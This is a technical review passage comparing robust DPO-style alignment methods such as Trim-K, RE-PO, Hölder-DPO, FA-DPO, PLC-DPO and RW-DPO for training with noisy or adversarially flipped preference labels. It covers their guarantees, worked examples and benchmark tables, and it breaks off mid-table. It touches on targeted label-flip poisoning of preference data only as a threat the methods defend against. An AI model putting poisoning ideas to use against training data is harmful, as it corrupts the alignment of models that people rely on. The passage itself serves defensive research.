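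The defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) assumes a limit on the number of flips but lets an adversary choose which labels to reverse. Its theory covers log-linear models, as rDPO's does. For any pair, the DPO gradient weights under the correct and flipped labels add up to 1. In a log-linear model, a flip therefore always changes that pair's gradient by the same vector, beta times the difference between the two answers' features. The length of this vector is the pair's impact score, which doesn't depend on which answer the label favours, so one can compute it before training.

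Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores. Soft-Trim-K keeps them at reduced weight, which decreases as the score rises, and a second setting controls how steeply it falls. Unlike ROPO's filter, neither method is designed to identify the flipped labels.

The guarantee for Trim-K holds for every possible set of at most K flips among N pairs. The gradient differs from that of DPO on the full clean data by no more than

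(cost of dropping clean pairs) + K × delta / (N − K)

where delta is the highest score among the remaining pairs. If training stays in a bounded region and the remaining data cover every direction in which it moves, the trained model also stays within a fixed distance of the clean one, however long training runs.

Whether trimming helps depends on the size of the first term. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs have a score of 1.5, the rest have 0.5, and K = 100. The worst 100 flips could shift plain DPO's gradient by 0.15. After trimming, flips can shift it by at most 0.056, but the general bound allows dropping the pairs to shift it by up to 0.20. Trimming therefore has the better guarantee only if the removed pairs are similar enough to the rest that dropping them shifts the gradient by much less than 0.20.

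The main experiment used 160,000 pairs from SHP and a log-linear model on fixed text features. The table gives the KL divergence from a model trained with DPO on the clean labels, so lower is better. Each corrupted dataset had 30% of its labels flipped, and both rDPO and the trimming methods were given the correct fraction of flipped labels.

| Method | No flips | Random flips | Flips on the highest-impact pairs | Targeted flips |
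|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with a penalty on parameter changes | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

For ordinary annotation errors, rDPO with the correct noise rate was clearly the best, and trimming barely improved on plain DPO because random flips fall on high-impact and low-impact pairs alike. Trim-K did very well when the flips fell on exactly the pairs it removes. Against targeted flips, Trim-K needed the penalty, which brought DPO down to 0.130 even without trimming. The experiments measured closeness to clean DPO, so they do not show which model writes better answers.

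The guarantee holds only if K is at least the true number of flips. Setting K too high reduces accuracy somewhat. With clean labels and K at 30% of the data, the divergence was 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for the soft version. In a separate test with 20% targeted flips, the researchers chose the K that gave the closest match to the clean model, which a practitioner would not have. Only 15 of the 36 selected values were large enough for the guarantee.

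When errors are random, K follows from the noise rate and the number of pairs. A rate of 20% in 10,000 pairs usually produces between 1,920 and 2,080 flips, so K should be at least 2,080. An upper limit on the rate is easier to find than the exact rate, and under uniform noise it can be derived from the labels alone. This is not possible when an adversary chooses the flips, which is the case the method was built for.

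## Estimating the rate during training

Some methods estimate the noise rate along with the model instead of fixing the rate or an upper limit in advance. RE-PO updates its estimate after every batch. Hölder-DPO trains the model first and then computes the share of wrong labels from the model's probabilities. Both need an assumption because the labels alone do not determine the rate.

### Models of unreliable annotators

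In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a model for several observers who classify the same items when nobody knows the right answers. Expectation-maximisation (EM) estimates both the answers and each observer's mistake rates by starting from a guess and alternating between two steps. The expectation step uses the current mistake rates to compute the probability of each possible answer. The maximisation step re-estimates the rates by counting each observer's mistakes, weighting each possible answer by its probability.

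Suppose three annotators who are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time label the same pair. The first chooses answer A and the other two choose B. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.3 / 0.7) × (0.3 / 0.7) = 1.65

which is a probability of 0.62, so the most reliable annotator outweighs the other two. The maximisation step credits the first annotator with 0.62 of a correct label and the others with 0.38 each. An annotator's new reliability is the average credit over all the pairs that annotator labelled.

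*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds on this model and on Crowd-BT, which extended it to pairwise comparisons in 2013. Crowd-BT estimates a Bradley-Terry score for each item and a reliability for each annotator. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies Dawid and Skene's approach to language models. Each annotator has a table of probabilities for giving each label, given the true preference, and the estimated reliabilities control the size of each pair's gradient.

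Dawid and Skene could estimate mistake rates because they assumed one right answer per item and had several labels for each item. In ranking tasks, an item usually appears in many comparisons, so its score has to fit all of them at once. Typical DPO data have one label per pair and two answers per prompt, so they contain neither repeated labels for a pair nor multiple comparisons for an answer.

### How RE-PO weights a label

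Cao and colleagues first called their method Robust Preference Optimization (RPO). They renamed it Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization (RE-PO) in a later version, which they presented at the 2026 ICLR conference.

RE-PO gives every label a hidden variable that records whether the label is correct. The reliability eta is the probability that an annotator's label is correct, so it equals 1 − epsilon for that annotator. Let s be sigmoid(m), the model's probability that the marked winner is better. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the label is correct is

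w = eta × s / [eta × s + (1 − eta)(1 − s)]

This is the expectation step. The maximisation step trains the model on the loss

w L(m) + (1 − w) L(−m)

where L is the DPO loss, and sets eta to the average w of the annotator's labels. Averaging over the whole dataset after every step would be slow, so the practical version moves eta part of the way towards the average of the current batch. The main runs use a step size of 0.1.

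The loss has the same form as label smoothing, but w changes with the model. The loss is lowest at s = w, and the gradient weight on the margin is w − s. The table uses a reliability of 0.9 and compares RE-PO with DPO and with cDPO at an assumed noise rate of 0.1.

| Model's probability s for the marked winner | Weight w | Gradient weight, RE-PO | Gradient weight, cDPO | Gradient weight, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
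| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Every margin is 0 at the start, so every weight is 0.90 and the first update is the same as in cDPO. Later the weights spread out. When s falls below 0.1, w falls below one half, so the reversed label gets more than half of the weight in the loss.

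Cao and colleagues write that this flips the direction of training, but a reversal happens only for an annotator whose estimated reliability, eta, falls below one half. The gradient weight w − s is positive whenever eta is above one half, and it equals that of the mixture likelihood at an assumed noise rate of 1 − eta. At s = 0.05, for example, the target is 0.32, so the update still raises the margin towards the recorded label, but less strongly than DPO would. A flipped label therefore loses most of its influence, and correct labels on similar pairs have to move the model the other way.

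The weight depends only on the model's probability and the annotator's reliability. Luo and colleagues instead give each comparison its own reliability, on a scale from fully trusting the label to fully reversing it.

RE-PO also works with other preference losses. It defines s as the sigmoid of the loss for the reversed label minus the loss for the recorded one. This gives sigmoid(beta × h) for DPO and sigmoid(2h / beta) for IPO, where h is the log-ratio gap. RE-PO's version of IPO is therefore the same as its version of DPO with beta replaced by 2 / beta, and it loses the finite target that IPO has for a single label. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the new objective can differ from the original when the loss is not a likelihood. Comparing IPO with its RE-PO version therefore tests a change of loss as well as a correction for noise.

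### What the convergence theorem assumes

Cao and colleagues prove that the reliability update finds the right answer under these conditions:

- the model's preference probabilities equal the true clean probabilities and stay fixed
- these probabilities are not all exactly one half on the annotator's pairs
- the update uses the expected average over the annotator's data, not a finite sample.

Repeated updates then converge to the annotator's true reliability from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1.

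The proof holds the preference probabilities fixed and treats eta as the only unknown. The log-likelihood is then strictly concave in eta, so it has a single peak, which lies at the true reliability. Each update raises the likelihood until it reaches that peak. For the earlier pair with p = 0.9 and a noise rate of 0.2, successive updates move an initial reliability of 0.90 to 0.86, 0.83, 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80.

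This calculation uses p = 0.9 in the update, but training is supposed to find that value. If the model's probability is wrong, the estimate of the noise rate is wrong too. For the same pair, with q = 0.74, the updates end at a noise rate of 0 if the model's probability for the first answer stays at 0.74, and at 0.25 if it stays at 0.98. A model that has learned q, as plain DPO does, therefore leads to an estimate of no flips, and an overconfident model leads to an estimate that is too high. Each model, combined with its estimated noise rate, fits the recorded labels as well as the correct model does, because the labels do not identify the noise rate.

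### Learning the model and the rate together

In actual training both quantities change, so the starting reliability affects the result. The next table shows full rounds of EM for the same pair, with unlimited labels and a model that starts at a margin of 0. The true noise rate is 0.2 and the clean preference is 0.9.

| Starting noise rate | Final noise rate | Final preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.745 |
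| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.785 |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.819 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.830 |

Each run stops at a different combination of estimates that fits q perfectly. Even the run that starts at the true rate ends at 0.12, because the model's preference probability starts near one half and training adjusts both estimates until they fit the labels. More labels would not change these results.

The estimated noise rate can also fall towards zero when a model is flexible enough to memorise individual labels. Suppose each pair has one label and its own margin, and the reliability estimate starts at 0.9. The first round sets every margin to 2.2 in favour of the labelled winner. Because the margins now match every label, the reliability estimate rises, which raises the margins further. The estimated noise rate falls from 0.1 to 0.012 in the second round and to 0.0002 in the third, however many labels are wrong.

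A language model lies between these extremes because it shares parameters across pairs, so it may learn common patterns before it memorises flipped labels. The theorem does not cover this process. Cao and colleagues call perfect calibration an idealised assumption and warn that a badly misaligned starting model could lead RE-PO to treat incorrect labels as reliable. They leave the extension to such models for future work.

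### The check on a small model

Cao and colleagues tested the reliability estimates on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model small enough to converge quickly. They treated GPT-4o's labels on pairs derived from UltraFeedback as the truth, then added different amounts of artificial noise to copies of the dataset. One test simulated a single annotator, and the other simulated two, one with the original labels and one whose labels became steadily noisier. The estimated reliabilities followed the reference values closely in both tests. In the second test, the estimate for the annotator with the original labels stayed stable while the estimate for the noisier annotator fell.

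This is good evidence that the estimates respond to added flips and distinguish noisier annotators from more careful ones. It is weaker evidence that they measure epsilon, because measuring agreement with GPT-4o also counts honest differences of preference as errors. When the model's margins are large, w is close to 1 for labels that agree with the model and close to 0 for the rest, so eta becomes the share of labels that agree with the model. If the small model ranks most pairs as GPT-4o does, this share will match the reference value even if no labels are flipped.

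A model can converge quickly without being calibrated. Testing the theorem's assumption directly would require labels drawn from known clean probabilities, so that one could compare the estimated preferences and the estimated noise rate with their true values.

### RE-PO's results

For the main experiments, Cao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on answers to UltraFeedback prompts and did not flip any labels. The datasets do not identify annotators, so they treated all labels as coming from one virtual annotator, with a single global rate eta. This simplification is reasonable if different annotators label similar pairs, since their average reliability then replaces eta in the formula.

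AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model as a judge to compare answers with reference answers. The table gives length-controlled percentage win rates, which adjust for the judge's bias towards longer answers. SimPO and CPO are preference losses that do not use a reference model.

| Loss | Mistral, standard | Mistral, smoothing | Mistral, RE-PO | Llama, standard | Llama, smoothing | Llama, RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
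| DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

RE-PO outperformed the standard loss in all eight comparisons, by 3.4 points on average, and outperformed smoothing in six. In the same experiment, rDPO scored 28.1 with Mistral and 37.3 with Llama, while Hölder-DPO scored 30.1 and 39.3. RE-PO added about 11% to training time on average, but between 32% and 40% for SimPO.

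The largest gain, from 28.5 to 35.5, depends on the settings. Cao and colleagues varied the starting reliability for this run and also measured performance on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

| Starting reliability | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 30.9 | 31.7 | 12.3 |
| 0.90 | 35.5 | 33.0 | 14.7 |
| 0.75 | 31.1 | 33.3 | 12.4 |
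| 0.55 | 31.4 | 32.0 | 11.8 |

The length-controlled score falls by more than 4 points when the starting value is above or below 0.9, although the raw win rate varies by only 1.6. The starting value should have made little difference if every run had converged to the same reliability early in training. Single training runs also differ by chance, so the table does not establish that 0.9 is the best starting value in general.

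The published algorithm updates eta after every batch, so the estimate can move even within a single pass through the data, though it may not move far. At the start every w equals eta, so the batch average equals the starting value. Suppose eta is 0.9 and the model later agrees with 70% of the labels at a margin of 1 and disagrees with the rest at a margin of −1. The average w is then 0.903, and a step of 0.1 moves eta from 0.9000 to 0.9003.

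The scores also varied with the step size:

| Step size | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 30.9 |
| 0.01 | 30.1 |
| 0.1 | 35.5 |
| 0.5 | 33.4 |
| 1.0 | 31.1 |

At a step size of 0.001 the reliability can change only slowly, so this run is close to the mixture likelihood with an assumed rate of 0.1. It beat plain DPO by 2.4 points. The other 4.6 points of the chosen setting's 7.0-point gain appeared only when eta could adapt faster, and only at some speeds. The other seven settings across the two sets of runs all beat DPO, with an average score of 31.3 and an average gain of 2.8 points. A practitioner who does not tune the settings on the benchmark should expect a gain closer to 2.8 points than to 7.0.

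MultiPref provides a more natural test because it identifies each of its 227 annotators, so RE-PO can estimate a separate reliability for each one. The length-controlled win rate rose from 28.8% with DPO to 31.8% with RE-PO for Mistral, and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. With a different judge, the gains were 2.7 and 4.1 points. RE-PO estimated that most annotators were highly reliable and gave a sizeable minority lower weights.

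Labels from several annotators on similar pairs can show who is more reliable, but they don't determine the overall noise rate if people's tastes also differ. Noise rates of 0 and 0.25 for two annotators produce the same distribution of labels as rates of 0.1 and 0.3 if the clean preference probabilities in the second case are 25% further from one half. An annotator with unusual tastes can also get a low reliability estimate without making any mistakes.

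### Hölder-DPO and the redescending property

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, estimate the share of wrong labels differently, starting from the redescending property, a standard idea in robust statistics. A loss has this property if a flipped label's influence on the trained model falls to zero as the model becomes more certain that the label is wrong.

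Influence here means how fast the best-fitting parameters change when a tiny share of flipped labels enters clean data. In plain DPO, a flipped label's gradient weight approaches 1 as its margin becomes more negative. At an assumed noise rate of 0.2, the weight approaches 0.8 in cDPO and 1.33 in rDPO, so none of the three losses is redescending.

Hölder-DPO replaces the DPO loss with

−(1 + gamma) × average of s^gamma + gamma × average of s^(1 + gamma)

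where s is again the model's probability for the marked winner. The new setting gamma is 2 by default. Differentiating gives a gradient weight of

gamma(1 + gamma) × s^gamma × (1 − s)²

At the default, this is 0.375 at a margin of 0, 0.07 at −2 and 0.002 at −4. A label that the model confidently rejects has almost no effect on training, whether the label was flipped or is correct and the model misranks the pair.

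The mixture likelihood, the sigmoid loss and Dr. DPO are all redescending, although Fujisawa and colleagues claim that no earlier alignment method is. The gradients of the first two fade for strongly rejected labels. The proof that Dr. DPO is not redescending divides each flipped pair's weight by the average over flipped pairs alone, but the Dr. DPO loss averages over the whole dataset. With the correct average, the weight of a strongly rejected label tends to zero.

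At gamma = 2 the Hölder-DPO loss for one label is 2s³ − 3s², and its values at m and −m always add up to −1. The default is therefore a symmetric loss, which explains its tolerance of uniform flips and also makes every target margin infinite. For gamma between 1 and 2 the target is finite:

log(q / (1 − q)) / (2 − gamma)

Gamma = 1 gives the plain DPO target. For weak preferences, gamma = 1 + 2 epsilon cancels the shrinkage from flipped labels, so choosing gamma amounts to choosing a noise rate. When gamma is above 2, a pair's margin can keep falling once it is clearly negative, even though most of the pair's labels favour the other answer. At gamma = 4 and q = 0.74, this happens when the margin is below −0.52.

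These targets come from an approximation in the loss. The method is based on the Hölder divergence, a measure of distance that contains an integral over all possible data. Fujisawa and colleagues replace this integral with an average over the recorded labels, and they acknowledge that the approximation is coarse and a limitation. Including both possible labels of each pair would put the minimum at s = q for every positive gamma, as in plain DPO. The method's tolerance of uniform flips at the default setting therefore depends on the approximation.

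### Estimating the share of wrong labels

To estimate the noise rate epsilon, Fujisawa and colleagues multiply the model's probabilities by an extra factor xi. If flipped labels have no influence, the remaining data are the clean distribution multiplied by 1 − epsilon, so the best xi should equal 1 − epsilon. This requires that the model can reproduce the clean distribution exactly, and that the clean distribution gives flipped labels a negligible probability (the tail assumption).

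A direct estimate of xi from the recorded labels can never be below 1, as Fujisawa and colleagues prove, and so can never detect noise. They therefore multiply it by the average s, which gives

xi = (average of s) × (average of s^gamma) / (average of s^(1 + gamma))

and an estimated noise rate of 1 − xi. If the model gives probability 1 to every correct label and 0 to every flipped one, the estimate is exact. The method then ranks all labels by s and marks the lowest-ranked ones as wrong, up to the estimated share.

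The tail assumption conflicts with ordinary Bradley-Terry preferences. At p = 0.6, an error-free annotator chooses the less popular answer 40% of the time, so the reverse of a typical label is not improbable. The table shows the formula's output at gamma = 2 if the model's preference probabilities exactly match the clean ones and every pair has the same p.

| Clean preference p | Estimate with no flips | Estimate with 20% flips |
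|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The estimate is correct only when preferences are unanimous. If training instead drives the margins towards infinity, as gamma = 2 tends to do, the estimate becomes the share of labels that disagree with the model. At p = 0.9, that share is 10% with no flipped labels and 26% with a noise rate of 0.2.

### Hölder-DPO's estimates in practice

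Fujisawa and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment of Chowdhury and colleagues with 10,000 pairs and known flips. The task suits the tail assumption because a sentiment classifier determines every clean label. The estimated noise rate was accurate up to a true rate of 0.2 and too low beyond that. At a true rate of 0.4, the estimate depended strongly on gamma. Precision is the share of marked labels that had been flipped. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the share of flips that would remain after removing the marked pairs.

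| Gamma | Estimated noise rate | Precision | Mean reward | Flips left after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 64% | 0.898 | 32% |
| 2 | 0.24 | 93% | 0.942 | 24% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 89% | 0.945 | 18% |
| 6 | 0.41 | 83% | 0.956 | 10% |
| 8 | 0.44 | 79% | 0.947 | 10% |

The best value of gamma in this experiment was 6, but identifying it required knowing the true noise rate or the true reward. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that matching gamma to the true rate would give the best performance and that this rate is usually unknown. They recommend 2 because it beat the other methods without further tuning. That is sensible advice for training, but with gamma at 2 the estimated noise rate was only about 60% of the true one.

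The estimates were nearly perfect on Golden HH, a version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-4's answers replace poor ones. The better answer is probably much easier to identify there, so flipped labels are easier to spot. Hölder-DPO also produced the best answers when 40% of the labels were flipped in OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset. Its win rate with Ministral-8B was 63.1%, against 60.6% for Dr. DPO, 58.0% for DPO and 57.4% for rDPO.

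The estimated noise rate for the original HH-RLHF labels was about 25%. Fujisawa and colleagues consider this consistent with earlier reports of heavy noise, but those reports mostly measured disagreement. The same default gave 24% on film reviews when the true rate was 40%, and the formula can give a positive estimate even when the data contains no flipped labels. The 25% is best read as the share of labels that do not fit the model's general pattern.

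The examples that Fujisawa and colleagues publish support this reading. In one, a user asks where to hide a camera among someone's belongings. Both answers help the user, and the annotator preferred the less informative one. Fujisawa and colleagues call this label a flip because the other answer is more helpful, but an annotator trying to limit harm would have chosen the same label on purpose.

Removing the marked pairs still improved the GPT-4 win rate of every method tested. DPO trained on the reduced dataset did better than Hölder-DPO trained on the full one. Pairs with two bad answers, or with labels that reflect conflicting goals, may be worth removing even if no one mislabelled them. Fujisawa and colleagues note that their approach treats minority opinions as noise, and advise against using it where those opinions matter.

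## Estimating the chance of error pair by pair

RE-PO can learn a separate noise rate for each annotator, but it treats all of one annotator's labels as equally reliable. The chance of error probably depends on the pair as well. For example, the predictions of Meta's reward model for *Llama 2* disagreed with the labels far more often on close pairs than on clear ones, although honest disagreement explains part of that gap. *When Human Preferences Flip* cites earlier research for the view that annotators make more mistakes on long or hard-to-read answers. Several methods therefore estimate a chance of error for each pair.

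### What an average rate does to unequal pairs

Suppose the error rate is 0.05 for one pair and 0.35 for another. rDPO corrects both pairs using the average rate, 0.2. The table shows the result for two strengths of clean preference.

| Clean preference p | Pair's own error rate | Observed preference q | Learned preference | Learned margin | Correct margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.85 |
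| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.86 | none (formula gives 1.10) | infinite | 2.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 2.20 |

At p = 0.7 the two learned preferences correctly average 0.70, but one is too strong and the other too weak. At p = 0.9 the reliable pair has no finite target, whereas plain DPO would give it a margin of 1.82. In both cases the unreliable pair gets less than half of its correct margin.

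The order of the preferences also changes. The reliable pair with p = 0.7 gets a stronger learned preference than the unreliable pair with p = 0.9, which cannot happen under uniform noise.

Symmetric losses avoid the wrong correction, but they still weight pairs unequally. Each pair's clean loss is weighted by 1 − 2 × its own error rate, which here is 0.9 for pairs with a 5% error rate and 0.3 for those with a 35% rate. A model that cannot fit every pair will therefore fit the error-prone ones less well.

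Separate rates also make identification harder, because n pairs now have 2n unknowns. Even someone who knew every clean preference could not reliably classify a single label. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is equally likely to be correct or flipped beforehand, the best possible test errs with probability

1 / (1 + exp(|reward gap|))

which is 27% for a gap of 1 and 10% for a gap of 2.2. Finding every flip in a dataset requires gaps of about log n, or roughly 10 for 20,000 pairs. Any useful estimate must therefore borrow information from other pairs.

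### FA-DPO: predicting flips from features

*When Human Preferences Flip* introduces Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), which predicts the flip probability of each pair with a logistic regression:

flip probability = sigmoid(weighted sum of features + constant)

The regression uses features based on each answer's length, its log-probability under the trained model and its implicit reward, which is beta times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to that under the reference model. For each quantity, the features are the two answers' average and absolute difference.

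The language model trains on the mixture likelihood, using each pair's own flip probability instead of a single assumed rate. At a margin of −2, a label with a flip probability of 0.05 has a gradient weight of 0.60, while one with a flip probability of 0.35 has a weight of 0.08. Plain DPO gives both a weight of 0.88. The weight is zero at a flip probability of one half and negative above it, where training moves the model against the recorded label.

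Training alternates between the two models within a single pass over the data. It begins with a warm-up that uses the language model's early state to fit the flip model, since neural networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise wrong labels. After that, training might update the flip model for 20 batches and then the language model for 50. On Golden HH with 20% of labels flipped, the warm-up raised accuracy from between 77% and 85% to between 97% and 99%.

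For the main tests, the researchers built an artificial flip model from the same kinds of features and reversed every label it gave a flip probability above 0.8. They adjusted this model until it reversed the desired share of labels. They gave FA-DPO only the length features so that its flip model would not match the artificial one exactly. The table shows results in per cent for Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback. Accuracy is measured on unflipped test labels, and win rates are against the model before preference training.

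| Method | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 20% | Accuracy, 40% | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 20% | Win rate, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.22 | 58.63 | 51.87 | 67.00 | 56.35 | 64.35 |
| rDPO | 70.13 | 61.70 | 47.67 | 65.60 | 54.85 | 57.80 |
| cDPO | 67.20 | 59.00 | 53.93 | 66.65 | 66.05 | 67.05 |
| ROPO | 70.75 | 58.93 | 54.07 | 66.80 | 65.55 | 67.25 |
| FA-DPO | 73.05 | 69.77 | 70.77 | 66.85 | 66.90 | 69.80 |

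FA-DPO's accuracy hardly falls as more labels are flipped, while every other method's accuracy is close to chance at 40% flips. The differences in win rate are much less clear. With 1,000 prompts, FA-DPO's lead over cDPO at 20% flips is well within sampling error. Larger models showed bigger gains. At 40% flips, Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 68.5% with FA-DPO, against 56.1% with the next-best methods.

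These tests suit FA-DPO unusually well. The artificial flips reverse every label on one side of a sharp boundary in the features and none on the other. A logistic regression can find such a boundary, but a method that uses a single noise rate for all pairs cannot represent it. Real annotators are unlikely to err so regularly. With the original labels, FA-DPO had the highest accuracy but no advantage in win rate.

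### What keeps the flip model from explaining away preferences

Suppose that on pairs of long answers, 62% of labels favour the better one. People may be divided about these answers and make no mistakes, in which case p = 0.62. Or they may strongly prefer the better answer, with p = 0.9, and mislabel 35% of the pairs. The flip model could fit the second explanation when the first is true.

The flip model's small size prevents some of this. Its seven adjustable parameters, one for each of six features plus a constant, are too few to mark labels as errors one at a time. The features also stay the same when the two answers are swapped, so both possible labels of a pair get the same flip probability, and the model can't single out wins for short answers as errors.

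These restrictions help only if length affects mistakes but not true preferences. The language model can then learn from short answers how strong preferences are, and the flip model can account for the weaker agreement on long ones as error. If people really are more divided about long answers, FA-DPO treats that disagreement as noise. The constant in the regression also acts as a uniform noise rate, and labels alone are not enough to identify it.

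One theorem in *When Human Preferences Flip* shows that correct flip probabilities lead to the clean preferences, and the other shows that correct preferences lead to the best-fitting flip model. Each theorem takes one of these as given, so neither covers training that starts with both unknown.

### PLC-DPO: correct, flipped or tied

Cho and colleagues dispense with features and use the margin itself. Their method, PLC-DPO, gives each pair three weights, for the possibilities that its label is correct, that it is flipped, and that the two answers are roughly tied. It computes them as follows:

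1. Subtract a running average of the margins from the pair's margin, and divide by their running standard deviation. Call the result z.
2. Give the three possibilities the scores z / 0.55, −z / 0.55 and −|z| / 1.15, each plus a constant for its starting weight.
3. Turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, in proportion to their exponentials.

The training loss mixes the DPO loss, the DPO loss for the reversed label and a loss that discourages large margins in either direction. The plain DPO loss gets more weight when no possibility is clearly the most likely, and it is the only loss used during the first 7% of training.

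With equal starting weights, a pair at z = −1 gets a flip weight of 0.91. After the blend with plain DPO, the reversed label has about 70% of the weight in the loss and the recorded label about 26%. PLC-DPO can therefore train against a recorded label, which RE-PO does only for annotators whose estimated reliability is worse than chance.

Because the first step subtracts the average margin, a below-average margin counts as evidence of a flip even when the model's preference matches the recorded label. For example, if the average margin is 1 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has z = −0.5, and the reversed label gets about 37% of the loss. Starting weights that favour correct labels would reduce this figure but would not remove the effect.

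Cho and colleagues measure the quality of the flip weights with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair has a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the AUROC was 0.731. The mean flip weight was 0.473 for flipped pairs and 0.197 for the rest.

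An AUROC of 0.731 still means many mistakes. If the scores of flipped and unflipped labels follow normal distributions with equal spread, marking the 20% of pairs with the highest flip weights would catch about 42% of the flips, and 58% of the marked labels would be unflipped. Even a model with the exact clean preferences might do no better. If every pair has the same clean preference p, such a model has an AUROC of exactly p, because error-free annotators also sometimes choose the less popular answer.

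Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons against DPO trained on the same data, while a method labelled rDPO won 55.5%. That rDPO baseline may not be the unbiased loss, because Cho and colleagues cite a paper on length bias for it instead of the one by Chowdhury and colleagues. With the original labels of the Nectar and ORPO-mix datasets, PLC-DPO did about as well as DPO. With 30% of labels flipped, its win rates rose to 72.3% and 69.5%, close to ROPO's 69.3% and 68.7%.

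An ablation on a small model supports reversing labels. The average win rate over four benchmarks was 59.0% for the full method, 51.6% without the flip option and 57.6% without the tie option. Removing both the warm-up and the safeguard for unclear cases lowered the win rate to 48.9%, below plain DPO.

### RW-DPO: a penalty on distrust

Luo and colleagues' Reliability-Weighted DPO (RW-DPO) gives each pair a reliability weight w between 0 and 1. Its loss is again the mixture likelihood, with 1 − w as the pair's flip probability. A pair with w = 1 trains as in DPO, one with w = 0.5 has no influence, and one with w = 0 trains with its label reversed.

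Freely chosen weights would be useless, because maximising the likelihood would set w = 0 for every label that contradicts the model and w = 1 for every label that agrees. RW-DPO therefore applies a penalty to −log w. The penalty rises steeply as w first drops below 1 and then levels off, so even a small reduction in w is penalised heavily, while fully reversing a label (w = 0) incurs a finite penalty.

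In practice, the penalty acts as a cutoff, c. The method divides each margin by a robust estimate of the standard deviation of all margins, without subtracting the average. A pair keeps its full weight unless this scaled margin is below −c. In the language-model experiment, c was 0.85. Weights then settle at about 0.72 for a scaled margin of −1.5 and 0.64 for −2, and never fall below 0.54. That setting only reduces the influence of suspicious labels, but a second setting can allow reversals.

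The user has to choose the cut instead of the noise rate. In their simulations, Luo and colleagues tried six cuts and three values of the second setting, and chose the combination with the lowest log-loss on clean validation labels. The table gives the relative error of the estimated preference weights when labels are flipped at random. The three columns with a fixed cut give the error without this search.

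| Flip rate | DPO | Mixture likelihood, tuned rate | RW-DPO, c = 1.25 | RW-DPO, c = 1 | RW-DPO, c = 0.85 | RW-DPO, full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.364 | 0.212 | 0.241 | 0.277 | 0.409 | 0.227 |
| 0.2 | 0.563 | 0.289 | 0.422 | 0.349 | 0.368 | 0.285 |
| 0.3 | 0.728 | 0.404 | 0.622 | 0.537 | 0.497 | 0.398 |
| 0.4 | 0.872 | 0.634 | 0.810 | 0.756 | 0.734 | 0.612 |

The best fixed cut falls as the flip rate rises, and a cut of 0.85 does worse than plain DPO at a rate of 0.1. The right choice of cut therefore still depends on the unknown rate. With a full search, RW-DPO is only slightly ahead of the mixture likelihood at rates of 0.2 and above, which is unsurprising because these flips really are uniform. Its advantage is clearer when no labels are flipped, and its error there stays close to DPO's.

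RW-DPO detects flipped labels well when the errors are obvious. Luo and colleagues flipped 5% or 10% of labels, all on pairs with a true reward gap of at least 3.5. RW-DPO reduced the weight of 95% of the flipped labels and only 0.8% of the others. PLC-DPO marked 99% of the flipped labels but also 15% of the others, so only 35% of the labels it marked were actually flipped, compared with 91% for RW-DPO.

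The evidence is much weaker in the language-model experiment that also tested cDPO and rDPO. The researchers chose the cut from three candidates by validation log-loss on one run with 20% flips, then used it for all the other runs. Win rates are again measured against DPO trained on the original labels, after two passes. The last three columns describe the labels whose weight RW-DPO reduced.

| Flip rate | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, PLC-DPO | Win rate, RW-DPO | Share of flips found | Share of unflipped labels marked | Share of marks that were flips |
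|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
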